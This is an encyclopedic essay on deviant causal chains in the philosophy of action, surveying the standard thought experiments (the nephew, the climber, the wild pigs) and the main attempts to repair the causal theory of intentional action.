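# Deviant causal chains and accidental success in theories of intentional action

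## The problem and its standard cases

In the philosophy of action, a deviant causal chain connects a person's mental states to a matching act or outcome, but in such an odd way that the person did not do the thing intentionally. For example, someone's desire for a rival's death might set off events that kill the rival, without the person having killed the rival intentionally. Most of the standard examples involve deaths, and most are far-fetched. They matter because they pose a problem for the causal theory of action, the view that behaviour is intentional action when the agent's mental states, such as desires, beliefs or intentions, cause it in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude deviant chains, and philosophers have argued for half a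 century over what it means.

### Reasons as causes

The theory's modern form goes back to "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson wanted to know how a reason explains an action. He argued that when a person does something for a reason, she has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He called the attitude a "pro attitude", a term that covered wants, urges, moral views, economic prejudices and passing whims. He called the attitude and belief together the primary reason, though "belief-desire pair" is now the more common name. People usually mention only the attitude or the belief when they explain an action. A sailor who says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing does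 not need to add that she wants to stop it.

Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action, which in 1963 went against a widely held doctrine. Philosophers influenced by the later Wittgenstein thought that giving a reason was different from giving a cause. They held that to give a reason is to redescribe what somebody did so that it makes sense, as when we say that a raised arm was a signal or that a strange remark was an insult. Davidson agreed that giving a reason redescribes the action, but he denied that this settles whether the reason is also a cause. People often redescribe events by their causes, as when they call an injury a burn.

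Davidson's main argument concerns the word "because". A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. Davidson took an example from A. I. Melden, in which a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal, knows that he can signal by raising his arm, and raises his arm. All of this could be true of a driver who was waving to a friend. He had a reason to raise his arm, but nothing in the story shows that he raised it for that reason. The essay also describes a poisoner who wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Davidson used this example to show that people can be wrong about their own reasons, but it also illustrates that there is a fact about which reason a person acted on. Both wants give the poisoner a reason to poison Charles, so if he acted on only one of them, how well each fits the deed cannot explain the difference.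 Davidson's answer is that he acted on the reason that caused him to act. Davidson presented this as an argument from the lack of a rival, since without a satisfactory alternative, only the causal reading promised to explain the link between reason and action.

The same essay gives the standard illustration of the common phrase "intentional under a description". A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light explains why he flips the switch, but it gives him no reason to alert a prowler he doesn't know about. The same event is therefore intentional under one description and unintentional under another, so the question "was it intentional?" is incomplete unless it specifies a description. Davidson later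 held, according to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an action is anything an agent does that is intentional under some description. A sneeze that alerts the prowler would normally fail that test, because no description of it names anything the man meant to do.

In 1963 Davidson held that talk of "the intention with which" someone acts introduces the primary reason and does not name a state of the agent. He had abandoned this view by "Intending" (1978). Someone may intend to build a squirrel house without ever nailing two boards together, so an intention can exist with no action for it to describe. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, reports general agreement that intentions cannot be reduced to desires or to belief-desire pairs. Intending to do something involves being settled on doing it, which a person who merely desires to do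 it may not be.

### The nephew, the climber and the wild pigs

Roderick Chisholm published the first of the three standard cases in 1966. He imagined a nephew who wants to kill his uncle and inherit a fortune. While the nephew is driving, the thought of the killing agitates him so badly that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Chisholm himself traced responsible action to the agent and not to any prior event, as Goldman explains in *Chisholm's Theory of Action*.

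The second story comes from Davidson's "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens, though he never chose to let go.

Davidson included the third story in the same essay and credited it to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him. He misses by a wide margin, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death.

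Each of these people wants a death or knowingly stands to gain by one, and in each case the desire helps to cause the death. If the causal theory required only a mental state that causes a matching result, it would count all three as intentional killers, which hardly anyone is willing to do. Keil says in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that if the culprit sincerely protests that he didn't mean to do it like that, the theory should be able to account for the protest.

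The stories count against the claim that mental causation is sufficient for intentional action. They do not show that it is unnecessary, since none of them contains an intentional action without a mental cause. Davidson's argument about "because" needed only the claim of necessity, and a footnote in his 1963 essay cancelled any suggestion that his two conditions were jointly sufficient. Speaks (2004), in his lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out the logical form. If a person does something intentionally, then there is some property such that she favours actions with that property, believes that her action has it, and does what she does as an effect of that attitude and that belief. A full account of intentional action also needs the converse, that an action with such causes is intentional, and this is false unless "cause" is changed to "cause in the right way".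 Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

A causal theorist could respond by claiming only that the causal condition is necessary. But actions have many kinds of causes, and a theory that names one of them without saying when it is sufficient has not said what intentional action is. The chapter *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005) likewise argues that in a complete account of agency, the causal condition should belong to a set of necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. The cases also matter in practice, because they block the inference from what a person wanted and what then happened to whether the person acted intentionally.

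Davidson's climber has only a desire and a belief, but requiring an intention as well would not solve the problem. In the version that Bernstein (2018) gives in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, a mountaineer intends to drop the man below him later, and forming that intention so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. Keil adds that the climber could lose control of his hands even after forming a proximal intention, meaning an intention to act right now. Davidson had already seen that adding a mental state leaves more to explain. If the climber's belief and desire produce a further want, the want to loosen his hold, we must explain both how they produced that want and how the want opened his hand. However many mental states the theorist adds, nervousness can still intervene between the last one and the movement of the climber's fingers.

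### Before the act and after it

The climber's case is one of basic deviance, because the causal chain goes wrong between his mental state and the movement of his hand. The gunman pulls the trigger just as he intends, but the chain then goes wrong between that act and the outcome he wanted from it, which is called consequential deviance. The labels vary from author to author; Keil lists "internal" and "external", "primary" and "secondary", and "antecedential" and "consequential" as rough equivalents.

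Barry has a gentler pair of examples that keeps nearly everything else the same. Robyn wants her cat off the windowsill and plans to get it off by waving a hand in its face. In the first version, she remembers how violently the cat lashes out when forced to do something it doesn't want to do. The thought of what she is about to do makes her hand shake, and the cat sees this and leaps. In the second version, she waves as planned, but before the cat notices, her wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, and the cat leaps in fright. Robyn has the same aim and gets the same result in both versions, and she doesn't move the cat intentionally in either, though in the second she does carry out the wave she planned.

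The most useful test for telling the two kinds of case apart is whether the agent did anything intentionally in producing the result. The gunman did, since he pulled the trigger and shot at his victim. The climber's loosening of his grip is not intentional under any description, so by Davidson's criterion it is not an action. Keil concludes that both kinds of case count against the causal theory if it is supposed to say what it is to do some particular thing intentionally, such as killing a man. If it is only supposed to say what it is to act intentionally at all, then only the basic cases count against it, because the gunman in the pigs case did act intentionally.

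Whether a causal chain goes astray inside or outside the agent's body does not determine which of the two kinds of deviance is involved. Keil reports Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his own nausea with an injection. The drug is useless, but he handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. The chain goes astray inside his body, but only after he has deliberately given himself the injection, so the case belongs with the pigs.

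Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, explains why basic deviance is the harder kind to describe. In his first case, a gunman shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise of the shot gives the victim a fatal heart attack. In his second, a servant who resents his employer wants to break the expensive vase he is carrying, and wanting this makes him so nervous that he drops it. The gunman's deviance shows up when we compare the events with his plan, because he intended to stop his enemy's heart with a bullet and the noise stopped it instead. The servant, like anyone else, has no comparable plan for how his wish should lead his fingers to move. People who clench a fist do not intend a particular impulse to travel down a particular nerve. At most, Pears suggests, they are like someone buying matches from a vending machine, who has a general intention to make the mechanism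 work in whatever way gets the matches out. An intention that general would not rule out the servant's nervousness, since nervousness is one of the ways a hand can come to open, so comparing the events with the plan does not reveal the deviance in his case.

Accounts of the nephew case differ. Keil makes him a reckless driver and groups him with the gunman as a clear case of someone who did something intentionally. In *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, the nephew's agitation makes him lose control of the car. He was driving intentionally until the crucial moment, but the movements that kill the uncle are not intentional, just as the climber's slackening grip is not, so the case is one of basic deviance. This second version seems better because it gives the agitation a role in causing the death.

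The nephew's case is also odd because he has no idea who the pedestrian is. Bernstein isolates this feature in a case where Jane plots to murder Jacintha with a hatchet, drives off to buy one, and kills a pedestrian she fails to see on the crossing, who turns out to be Jacintha. Jane is perfectly calm, she is driving intentionally, and she is on the road because of her murder plan, so any deviance comes after a deliberate act. The nephew's story combines the climber's nerves with Jane's coincidence, and either alone is enough to make the killing unintentional. The nephew would still not kill his uncle intentionally if he recognised him an instant before his hands jerked at the wheel, or if he stayed calm and simply failed to see who was crossing.

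### Luck without a strange route

Deviance is easy to confuse with luck, partly because the famous cases often involve both, but a lucky success need not be deviant. Suppose a woman wants to open a combination lock and doesn't know its four-digit code. She guesses 4071, and the lock opens. The causal route isn't deviant, because she planned to enter some digits and have the lock open if they were right, and each step happened as planned. But her chance of success was one in ten thousand. Her success is accidental because she got the outcome she intended mainly by chance.

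She certainly entered the digits intentionally and was trying to open the lock. Whether she opened it intentionally or by luck is much less clear than the verdict on the wild pigs. If she worked through all ten thousand codes, she would clearly have opened it intentionally, although the successful attempt would look just like the lucky one.

A causal chain can, however, be deviant even when success doesn't depend on luck. Suppose the valley is so full of nervous pigs that any gunshot would make them trample the victim, and the gunman doesn't know about them. His shot is then almost certain to kill, however badly he aims, but the death still comes about in a way he didn't plan.

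Most of the stock examples combine an odd causal route with luck. In Barry's example, Andy, a terrible basketball player who believes he is good at free throws, flings the ball wildly and it veers off to the right. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that turns on a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. If the wild throw had gone in without the fan, it would have been a fluke of the same sort as the lucky code. Someone who denies that Andy made the shot intentionally, or that the gunman killed intentionally, may be reacting to the peculiar route, the long odds, or both, and we cannot tell which from these examples.

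Luck also differs from uncertainty. Pears borrows from Davidson the example of a typist who is trying to make two carbon copies without knowing whether the second sheet of carbon paper is transferring the letters. If it is, he is making both copies intentionally. His uncertainty doesn't make the copying any less intentional, presumably because typing through carbon paper is a good way to make copies, whereas entering a random code is a very poor way to open a lock.

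### Intending an outcome and bringing it about intentionally

The English philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe distinguished three uses of the concept of intention, which Davidson lists as acting with an intention, acting intentionally, and intending to act. Someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts is an example of the last. People confuse the other two when they talk about outcomes. To intend an outcome, in the sense at issue, is to act in order to get it, whether or not it comes about. To bring it about intentionally, the agent must also succeed, and in a way that makes the outcome the agent's intentional doing and not only a fulfilled wish.

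When the gunman pulls the trigger, he is acting in order to kill, whatever happens next. The bullet may hit and kill the victim, miss and leave him unharmed, or miss and stampede the pigs, which trample him to death. The gunman kills intentionally only in the first case. The three cases can't be distinguished by what he wanted, believed or chose, because they differ only in what happened after the shot.

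The climber and the nephew do not even intend the death in this sense, since neither is doing anything in order to bring it about when it happens. Bernstein's mountaineer does have a plan, but only to act later. Jane is harder to classify. Her trip to the shop is a step towards murder, so in a way she is already acting in order to kill, yet Bernstein holds that she has merely begun to prepare. The woman at the lock clearly intended to open it, and the only remaining question is whether she did so intentionally.

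So two people can seem to disagree about the stampede when they are answering different questions. One says that the gunman intended the death, and the other says that he did not kill the victim intentionally. They can both be right, and a definition of what the first person means by "intended" need not specify how the death came about.

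## Repairing the causal theory with plans and immediate causes

An account of intentionally bringing about an outcome has to specify how the outcome came about. In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul finds at least two conditions in the causal theory of action: a relevant intention must cause the event, and the event must accord sufficiently with what the agent had in mind. Philosophers have tried to tighten both. They address the stampede case by requiring the outcome to come about roughly as the agent planned, and the climber case by requiring the climber's intention to cause his movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between.

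### Matching the plan

Someone who sets out to kill a man by shooting him usually expects to aim, pull the trigger and hit him with a bullet that kills him. Jerome Shaffer used this fact in 1968 to answer Chisholm's story of the nephew. As Keil reports, Shaffer proposed that when an end requires a means, a person brings about the end intentionally only if he brings about the means intentionally. The nephew killed his uncle by hitting him with a car, but he didn't hit him intentionally, so he didn't kill him intentionally. Similarly, the gunman's victim died because pigs trampled him, and the gunman can't have set them running intentionally, because he hadn't noticed them.

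Shaffer's condition covers the steps towards an end, but an agent also relies on events taking their usual course after his last step. Later versions therefore compare the whole course of events with the plan. *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains* (Mele 1987) examines in detail a version that Myles Brand offered in 1984. On Brand's account, an action is intentional if the person has a plan that includes it and follows that plan in doing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Mele and Moser later made a rough fit with the plan a requirement for non-basic actions, which a person performs by doing something else, as a gunman kills by shooting.

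The stampede fails this requirement because the gunman planned for a bullet to strike his victim, and his plan did not involve the pigs. The requirement also gives the right result when an agent adapts to a surprise. If the gunman sees the pigs bolt and opens a gate so that they can reach his victim, the death fits his new plan, and he has killed the man intentionally.

It is hard to say how closely events must match the plan. Suppose a gunman aims at the heart, but the bullet goes through a lung and the victim dies of that wound. Hardly anyone would deny that he killed the man intentionally, so the theory can't demand an exact match. Many gunmen wouldn't even have a view about which organ the bullet should destroy. Keil argues that plans normally leave such details blank, as novels do. Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact of the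 matter, whereas every real shoulder either has one or doesn't. When a plan is carried out, whatever happens fills in its blanks. Keil thinks the pigs fill in a blank too, because the gunman never considered them and so never planned to avoid them. He concludes that the stampede doesn't strictly depart from any element of the gunman's plan.

This seems to go too far, because most people who shoot at someone do plan to hit him. Keil replies that a gunman with so specific an intention, such as to kill with a well-aimed shot to the head, has failed to do what he intended, so his case isn't one of deviance. But a person can aim to kill someone, have a plan for doing it, and get what he was aiming at even though the plan fails, which is a natural description of the stampede. Keil's argument is stronger against the hope of a precise rule, since no plan specifies which departures from it matter.

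Keil also imagines a gunman whose bullet bounces off a rock before hitting the victim in the head. The gunman planned to hit the man in the head and did so, but he presumably expected the bullet to travel in a straight line, so it is unclear whether the killing went to plan. Keil also discusses Carl Ginet's example of a football match, in which a forward kicks the ball hard at the goal and it goes in after the goalkeeper's touch slightly changes its path. Ginet says that the forward scored intentionally, and requires only that an agent not be too lucky. If the gunman's bullet was on target and merely grazed the rock, his case is like the forward's. If it was flying wide until the rock turned it towards the victim, his case is much more like the stampede. The size of the detour seems to matter less than whether the agent would have succeeded without it.

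Christoph Lumer's test for which departures count is whether the agent would have acted in the same way if he had known about the complication in advance. The forward would have kicked the ball just as he did, so he scored intentionally. A gunman who knew that his shot would miss would normally have aimed better. Keil adopts the test, but it can give the wrong result when people don't care how they get what they want. If the gunman had known that a wild shot would stampede the pigs over his victim, he might gladly have fired that shot. By this test, he would then have killed intentionally, even though he knew nothing about the pigs.

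Keil's discussion suggests that this result is wrong. He describes a woman who tries to end her life by several methods at once, survives them all, and dies of pneumonia three days later. She might have accepted any way of dying, but Keil denies that her intention covered every conceivable one, because counting them all as intended would blur the distinction between what people do and what happens to them. If he is right, an agent's indifference to how a result comes about isn't enough to make it intentional, and Lumer's test needs a further restriction.

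A rough match still reasonably explains why the stampede differs from a successful shooting. But it doesn't rule out success by luck, since the woman who opened the combination lock by guessing 4071 followed her plan perfectly.

### Leaving no room for nerves

Comparing events with a plan doesn't help with the climber, because people have no plans for how their wishes should move their fingers. Keil explains that Brand dealt with such cases separately, by requiring "no causal space" between the mental state and the start of the physiological process that moves the body, which he called proximate causation. The climber's desire made him nervous, and his nervousness loosened his hold, so the desire was not the proximate cause and he did not act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1992 version by Mele, in which the proximate cause has to be the forming of an intention to do the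 thing in question.

John Searle's distinction between two kinds of intention leads to a similar repair. A prior intention is an intention to do something in the future. It may never lead to action, as McDowell (2011) explains, because the person may forget, change her mind or meet an obstacle. People also act intentionally on the spur of the moment, with no prior intention. An intention in action is the intention a person has in doing what she is doing now. Searle required the content of the intention to remain effective throughout the action. A climber who planned to drop his partner later had a prior intention, but when his nerves loosened his grip, no intention in action caused his hand to open.

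An obvious objection is that nerves and muscles always lie between an intention and a movement. Keil points out that a gap in space and time doesn't normally stop a movement from being intentional, so Brand needs to say what must not happen in the gap. John Bishop, whom Keil quotes, doubted that the idea of a proximate cause makes any more sense than that of "proximate" points on a line, where there is always another point between any two.

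Brand's wording partly avoids this objection. He ruled out a gap only before the physiological process begins, and the signals in the climber's nerves are part of that process. But the process itself can go wrong. In 2003 Mele described several versions of the climber's story, which Keil summarises. In one, the climber's intention sends signals towards his muscles, but the signals unnerve him and never reach them. In another, the signals arrive and his fingers start to move, which unnerves him so much that his grip gives way. The intention starts the physiological process in both versions, and in the second it also starts the movement, but Mele denies that the climber performs the action of dropping his partner in either.

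Searle's requirement handles the second version better than Brand's, because the climber's intention has stopped guiding his fingers by the time they let go. The requirement's meaning is less clear once an effect has left the body. Keil observes that a gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective while the bullet is in the air. And if remaining effective just means that the agent controls his movements, the causal theorist has to explain control in causal terms before relying on it, which is the task of theories of guidance.

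Shortening the interval between intention and action doesn't remove the problem either. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, discusses Dorothy Mitchell's suggestion that an intention present at the time of acting causes the action almost at once, leaving no time for a deviant route. Bishop replied that even such an intention could make the agent move involuntarily "at the very last minute", just as he intended. A climber might decide to let go now and be so jolted by the decision that his hand springs open. He has no time to think or become anxious about what he is doing, yet he hasn't let go intentionally.

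Magill also finds it hard to see how an intention that leaves no time for second thoughts could be a reason for acting. Reasons count for or against actions, and such an intention comes too late to do either. This objection is less damaging, because a causal theorist could say that the agent's desires and beliefs are her reasons and that the intention only puts them into effect.

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* compares two thought experiments which suggest that counting the links in the chain is the wrong approach. In Christopher Peacocke's, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates her nerves to produce the movement she intended. Peacocke denies that the patient has acted, because she did not originate the movement. In Bishop's, an assistant holds together the wires that connect a patient's nerves. This patient seems to move her own body,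 although her movement also depends on someone else's deliberate act.

Peacocke responded with a rule that the chain from intention to movement must not run through another person's intentions. The neurophysiologist breaks this rule. Magill argues that the assistant doesn't, though he may appear to, because the chain runs through the wires and the assistant's intention only keeps them in place. Whether or not this is the best way to distinguish the cases, both patients have something extra between intention and movement, and only one of them fails to act. A requirement of immediacy either excludes both or, if relaxed to allow for the wires, needs another principle to exclude the neurophysiologist.

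In 1987 Mele was more optimistic, believing that philosophers had solved the problems of basic and consequential deviance. But he had found an action that met both kinds of requirement and still wasn't intentional. Fred is taking a multiple-choice test. He circles the letters on the question sheet for the answers he is sure of, intending to copy them to the answer sheet later. For question 45 he is confident that the answer is "bee", which is option (a), but his pencil slips and he circles (b). By luck, (b) is correct. Later he sees the circle and fills in the space for (b), intending to give the right answer.

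Fred follows his plan, which is to give the right answer by filling in that space. His intention causes him to fill it in, with no intervening nervousness. Yet he doesn't give the right answer intentionally, because his getting it right is too much of an accident. Mele called this tertiary waywardness. The deviance occurs before Fred forms the intention on which he acts.

A defender of plan matching could reply that Fred departed from a larger plan, since he started the test with a strategy of circling only the letters of answers he believed were right. Mele accepts that Fred could still have had a more detailed plan of this kind when he filled in the answer sheet, in which case he failed to follow it. But Fred need not have had one. An hour into a test, he could easily be thinking only of copying what he had circled. His success then has the same flaw as the guess at the lock, because he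 does exactly what he planned but nothing he knows explains why he is right.

### Awareness as the source of the trouble

Magill approaches basic deviance by asking what makes the climber nervous, and answers that the immediate cause is the climber's awareness of what he is thinking of doing. The same is true of a case by Harry Frankfurt, in which a man at a party has to spill his drink to signal the start of a robbery. When the moment comes, he is so nervous that his hands tremble and the drink spills. In both cases, an intention or desire makes the man think about the act, the thought makes him nervous, and the nervousness produces the movement.

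Magill therefore looks for a cause of action that the agent isn't directly aware of, since such a cause couldn't unnerve him in this way. He proposes a mechanism, which he calls the Will, that responds to the agent's desires, intentions and judgments in ways affected by training and habit. It sets up an "action schema", a pattern of instructions to the muscles, and the agent has a sense of control when the feedback from his muscles matches the schema. The process that opens the climber's hand bypasses the Will.

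On this view, the schema, rather than any earlier mental state, determines the agent's intention in acting. Magill gives the example of someone who plans to step on and off the bottom stair to ward off cramp, gets lost in thought, and finds himself halfway up the staircase. He never intended to climb the stairs and had no reason to, but his movements weren't a series of spasms. Magill says he climbed the stairs intentionally and cites the coordination of his steps as evidence.

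The proposal also gives a clear answer to a difficult case of Peacocke's. On Monday, a servant decides to break his master's vase on Wednesday. He knows that picking it up will make him so nervous that he drops it, and he relies on this. He then forgets about the nerves but keeps an ordinary intention to break the vase. On Wednesday he picks it up and drops it out of nervousness. Peacocke says that releasing the vase was intentional relative to Monday's intention but not relative to Wednesday's. Magill says that the servant did intend on Monday that his grip would release, but that the release was not an intentional action. Magill's description seems better, because a person can plan to exploit his own trembling, as he can a herd of pigs, without the trembling becoming something he does.

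Still, keeping the mechanism out of the agent's awareness removes only one source of error. An agent isn't aware of a sudden spasm beforehand either, and we wouldn't count it as an action. Magill's account therefore depends mostly on his requirement that the mechanism respond suitably to the agent's attitudes, and he asks whether this sensitivity might make the mechanism redundant. He replies that agents seem to know at once whether they are acting. The climber couldn't work this out by comparing his movement with his desire, because the two match. Nor could he infer it from his nervousness, because people can act partly out of nervousness, as Adam Morton pointed out. This is a good reason to look for something in the movement itself that the agent can detect. It is weaker evidence for Magill's particular mechanism, since feedback from the muscles could inform the agent even if his awareness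 had nothing to do with why the climber's case was deviant.

### From a thought to a movement

Some causal theorists have hoped that science would describe the right kind of causation. Alvin Goldman wrote in 1970 that a complete explanation of how wants and beliefs lead to action would need a lot of neurophysiology, and that it was unfair to expect philosophers to supply it. Keil objects that physiologists wouldn't know which processes to look for until someone had sorted the deviant cases from the normal ones. A nervous hand need not be physiologically unusual.

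Work on motor representations tries to use this kind of evidence more specifically. Pacherie (2000), in *The Content of Intentions*, says that Searle's distinction solves several difficulties for earlier causal theories but doesn't explain what each kind of intention represents or how the two are connected. She draws on cognitive neuroscience to address these questions. Chen (2025), in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, describes her later model as having three levels of intention. A distal intention sets a general goal, such as attending a conference. A proximal intention fits the plan to the situation the agent can now perceive. A motor intention represents the movement in a form the body can carry out, and monitors and corrects it from moment to moment.

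This raises what Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia called the interface problem. A sentence can express the content of an intention to pick up a cup, but a motor representation specifies things like the timing and force of a grip. The two often match, and not by accident, so there must be some explanation of how the intention leads to the right movement. Chen reviews four answers.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia themselves suggest that an intention can point to a motor representation without translating it. Someone can say "follow that route" while pointing to a line on a map, and an intention might similarly have the content "do that". Myrto Mylopoulos and Pacherie add an intermediate layer. They propose that people who have performed an action before have an "executable" concept of it, linked to a motor schema, a stored outline of how such movements go. Chen reports much the same objection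 to both answers. The agent still has to select the right motor representation or schema, and this seems to require the translation the theories were supposed to avoid.

The other two answers deny that the formats are so far apart. Joshua Shepherd holds that some intentions have both kinds of content. He cites an experiment by Day and colleagues in which people moved a cursor towards a target while the screen gave false feedback about where their hands were. Their movements gradually adjusted to compensate, but less so when they aimed farther from where they had usually reported aiming. Chen reasonably replies that this shows only a close connection between intending and moving. Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani go further and argue that intentions and motor representations share a motor format. Among other evidence, they cite a study in which the words "long" and "short" on rods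 affected how people reached for the rods. This influence doesn't establish a common format either.

Even a complete solution to the interface problem might not solve the problem of deviance. In Chen's main example, John intends to get down on one knee to propose. The stress gives him cramps, which bring him down onto his knee so smoothly that he doesn't notice them. His movement matches both his intention and his normal motor representation of kneeling, but he hasn't knelt intentionally. Chen also describes a golfer whose anxiety makes his muscles tense and relax in the exact pattern of his usual swing. Chen thinks the problem arises because motor representations track whether a movement is going properly, regardless of whether the intention caused it in the right way.

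In another of Chen's cases, a neurological condition unrelated to Jane's intention makes her arm rise just as she is about to raise it. This case doesn't trouble the causal theory, because her intention doesn't cause the movement. John and the golfer are better counterexamples, but only to theories on which it is enough for the motor representation to match the movement. A causal theorist could also require the motor representation to produce the movement. John wouldn't meet that requirement, because his cramps produce the movement instead. A harder case would be one in which the golfer's anxiety triggers the motor representation of his practised swing, and his motor system then carries out the swing in the usual way. It isn't obvious whether he would be swinging intentionally, and knowing more about the format of his motor representations wouldn't settle the question.

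### Causes that are too specific

McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, instead questions whether the agent's matching mental state causes the result at all. He relies on Stephen Yablo's idea that causes should be proportional to their effects. A cause is proportional when a more general description of it would not have been enough for the effect and a more precise one is not needed.

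Yablo's example is a pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck at all red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. Saying that she pecked because it was scarlet wrongly suggests that she wouldn't have pecked at a crimson one, while saying that she pecked because it was coloured wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a blue one.

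McDonnell applies this to the climber by asking which features of his thought made him nervous. Presumably he was unnerved by the idea of deliberately harming someone for his own benefit, not by anything specific to ropes or grips. Other thoughts of that general type would have unnerved him just as much, so the proportional cause of his nervousness is a thought of that type, which isn't specific enough to match the loosening of his hold on the rope. The story seemed to be a counterexample because it appeared to contain a mental state that both caused the movement and matched it. According to McDonnell, the state that matches is too specific to be the proportional cause, so the story is no longer a counterexample.

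His other two cases concern perception and knowledge, and none of his cases resembles the stampede, but the account extends to it. The noise of the gun startled the pigs, and they would still have bolted if the man had been shooting at a tin can. His intention to kill was more specific than it needed to be to cause the stampede, so it wasn't the proportional cause of the stampede or of the death that followed. To that extent, proportionality covers both basic and consequential deviance.

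The same reasoning also seems to rule out ordinary successes. Suppose the gunman's bullet goes straight through his victim's heart. The shot would have been just as deadly if he had only intended to wound the man, so his intention to kill was again more specific than the death required. A strict requirement of proportionality would imply that he didn't kill the man intentionally. McDonnell recognises a related problem with everyday causal claims. We say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, although many other poisons would have done so too. He therefore leaves open whether proportionality determines which causal claims are true or only which are good to assert, and he suggests that causal theorists simply add a proportionality clause to their theories. But a clause strict enough to rule out the claim about hemlock would also imply that the gunman didn't kill his victim intentionally.

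The requirement can also be too weak. Imagine a climber who once dropped a friend and is now calm about everything except the thought of loosening his grip on a rope. A more general thought would not have unnerved him, so this thought is the proportional cause of his nervousness, just as scarlet would be the proportional cause of pecking in a pigeon that pecked only at scarlet things. If the thought makes his hand shake and the rope slips through it, he satisfies McDonnell's requirement without letting go intentionally.

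## Repairing the causal theory with guidance, sensitivity and skill

A climber whose hand shakes open has lost control of it, and requiring a more immediate or less specific cause doesn't explain what that control is. Some philosophers have therefore tried to explain what control is and add it to the causal theory. Others think an account of control would make the causal theory unnecessary.

### Guidance while the movement happens

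Harry Frankfurt took the second approach in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He objected that causal theories identify actions by earlier events, which may be over by the time the person moves. Such theories allow that a person could lose touch with his body at the moment he starts to act. Frankfurt proposed asking instead whether the person is guiding the movement while it is happening.

Frankfurt started from the broader notion of purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive when some mechanism would adjust its course to compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustment. Sometimes the mechanism belongs to a part of the body. When a person's pupils widen in fading light, for example, a local process controls them and the person does nothing. Purposive behaviour is action when the agent guides it, which doesn't require a sophisticated mind.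 Frankfurt's example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a spider that directly controls its own movements as it walks across a table.

Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver who lets his car coast downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and he is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the brake or the wheel. Frankfurt says the car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Guidance therefore depends on what the driver would do if something went wrong, even if nothing does.

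Frankfurt's view seems to be right about the climber. Once his nerves loosen his grip, he can't tighten it, so he isn't guiding his hand. The view also works for Mele's version, in which the climber's nerves fail only after his fingers start to move, because he loses the power to correct the movement partway through. If he instead felt the rope slipping and let it run when he could easily have caught it, Frankfurt's view would imply that he was guiding his hand. That also seems right, since he would be dropping his partner on purpose.

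Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, uses Frankfurt's idea against causal theories in general. He argues that the climber and stampede cases are convincing because the agent lacks control. If control is necessary for intentional action, then having the right mental causes isn't sufficient, and the causal theory is false even if it can be repaired to handle particular examples. Di Nucci admits that this argument is too quick, because a causal theorist might be able to explain control in causal terms.

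Di Nucci also gives an example to show that matching the plan is no substitute for control. Ian shoots at Jen, meaning to put a bullet through her forehead. Halfway there, an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet and steers it to the spot Ian intended. Di Nucci says that Ian didn't kill Jen at all, let alone intentionally, even though the result matched his plan exactly.

Suppose instead that the superhero only watches, because Ian's aim is good enough. Di Nucci suggests that both of them may then have guidance over the bullet and both may kill Jen intentionally, since the superhero could easily have saved her. It is odd to say that someone who merely stood by killed her. This result comes from treating readiness to intervene as control, which also causes trouble within Frankfurt's own work. In 1969 Frankfurt described someone who acts of his own accord while another person waits to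 make sure he does the same thing if he wavers. He used the example to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise. Di Nucci argues elsewhere that this example is incompatible with the guidance view. The two are at least in tension, because if acting requires the power to correct one's course, someone whom another person would prevent from correcting it may not be acting.

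### Whether guidance is a kind of causation

Frankfurt presented guidance as a rival to causal theories, but it is hard to see how guidance could work without causes. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, points out that without some mechanism linking the agent to the movement, how she guides it would be a mystery, and that Frankfurt is vague about this link. Frankfurt's own definition of purposive behaviour mentions a causal mechanism. A cause can also continue throughout its effect, as when someone keeps a door shut by leaning on it. Aguilar describes how causal theorists apply this idea to intentions, which precede the movement and then accompany and sustain it.

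Di Nucci accepts that causal mechanisms may make up guidance, but he denies that they must include a desire or intention whose content matches the action. So he and the causal theorists disagree mostly about mental states, not about causation.

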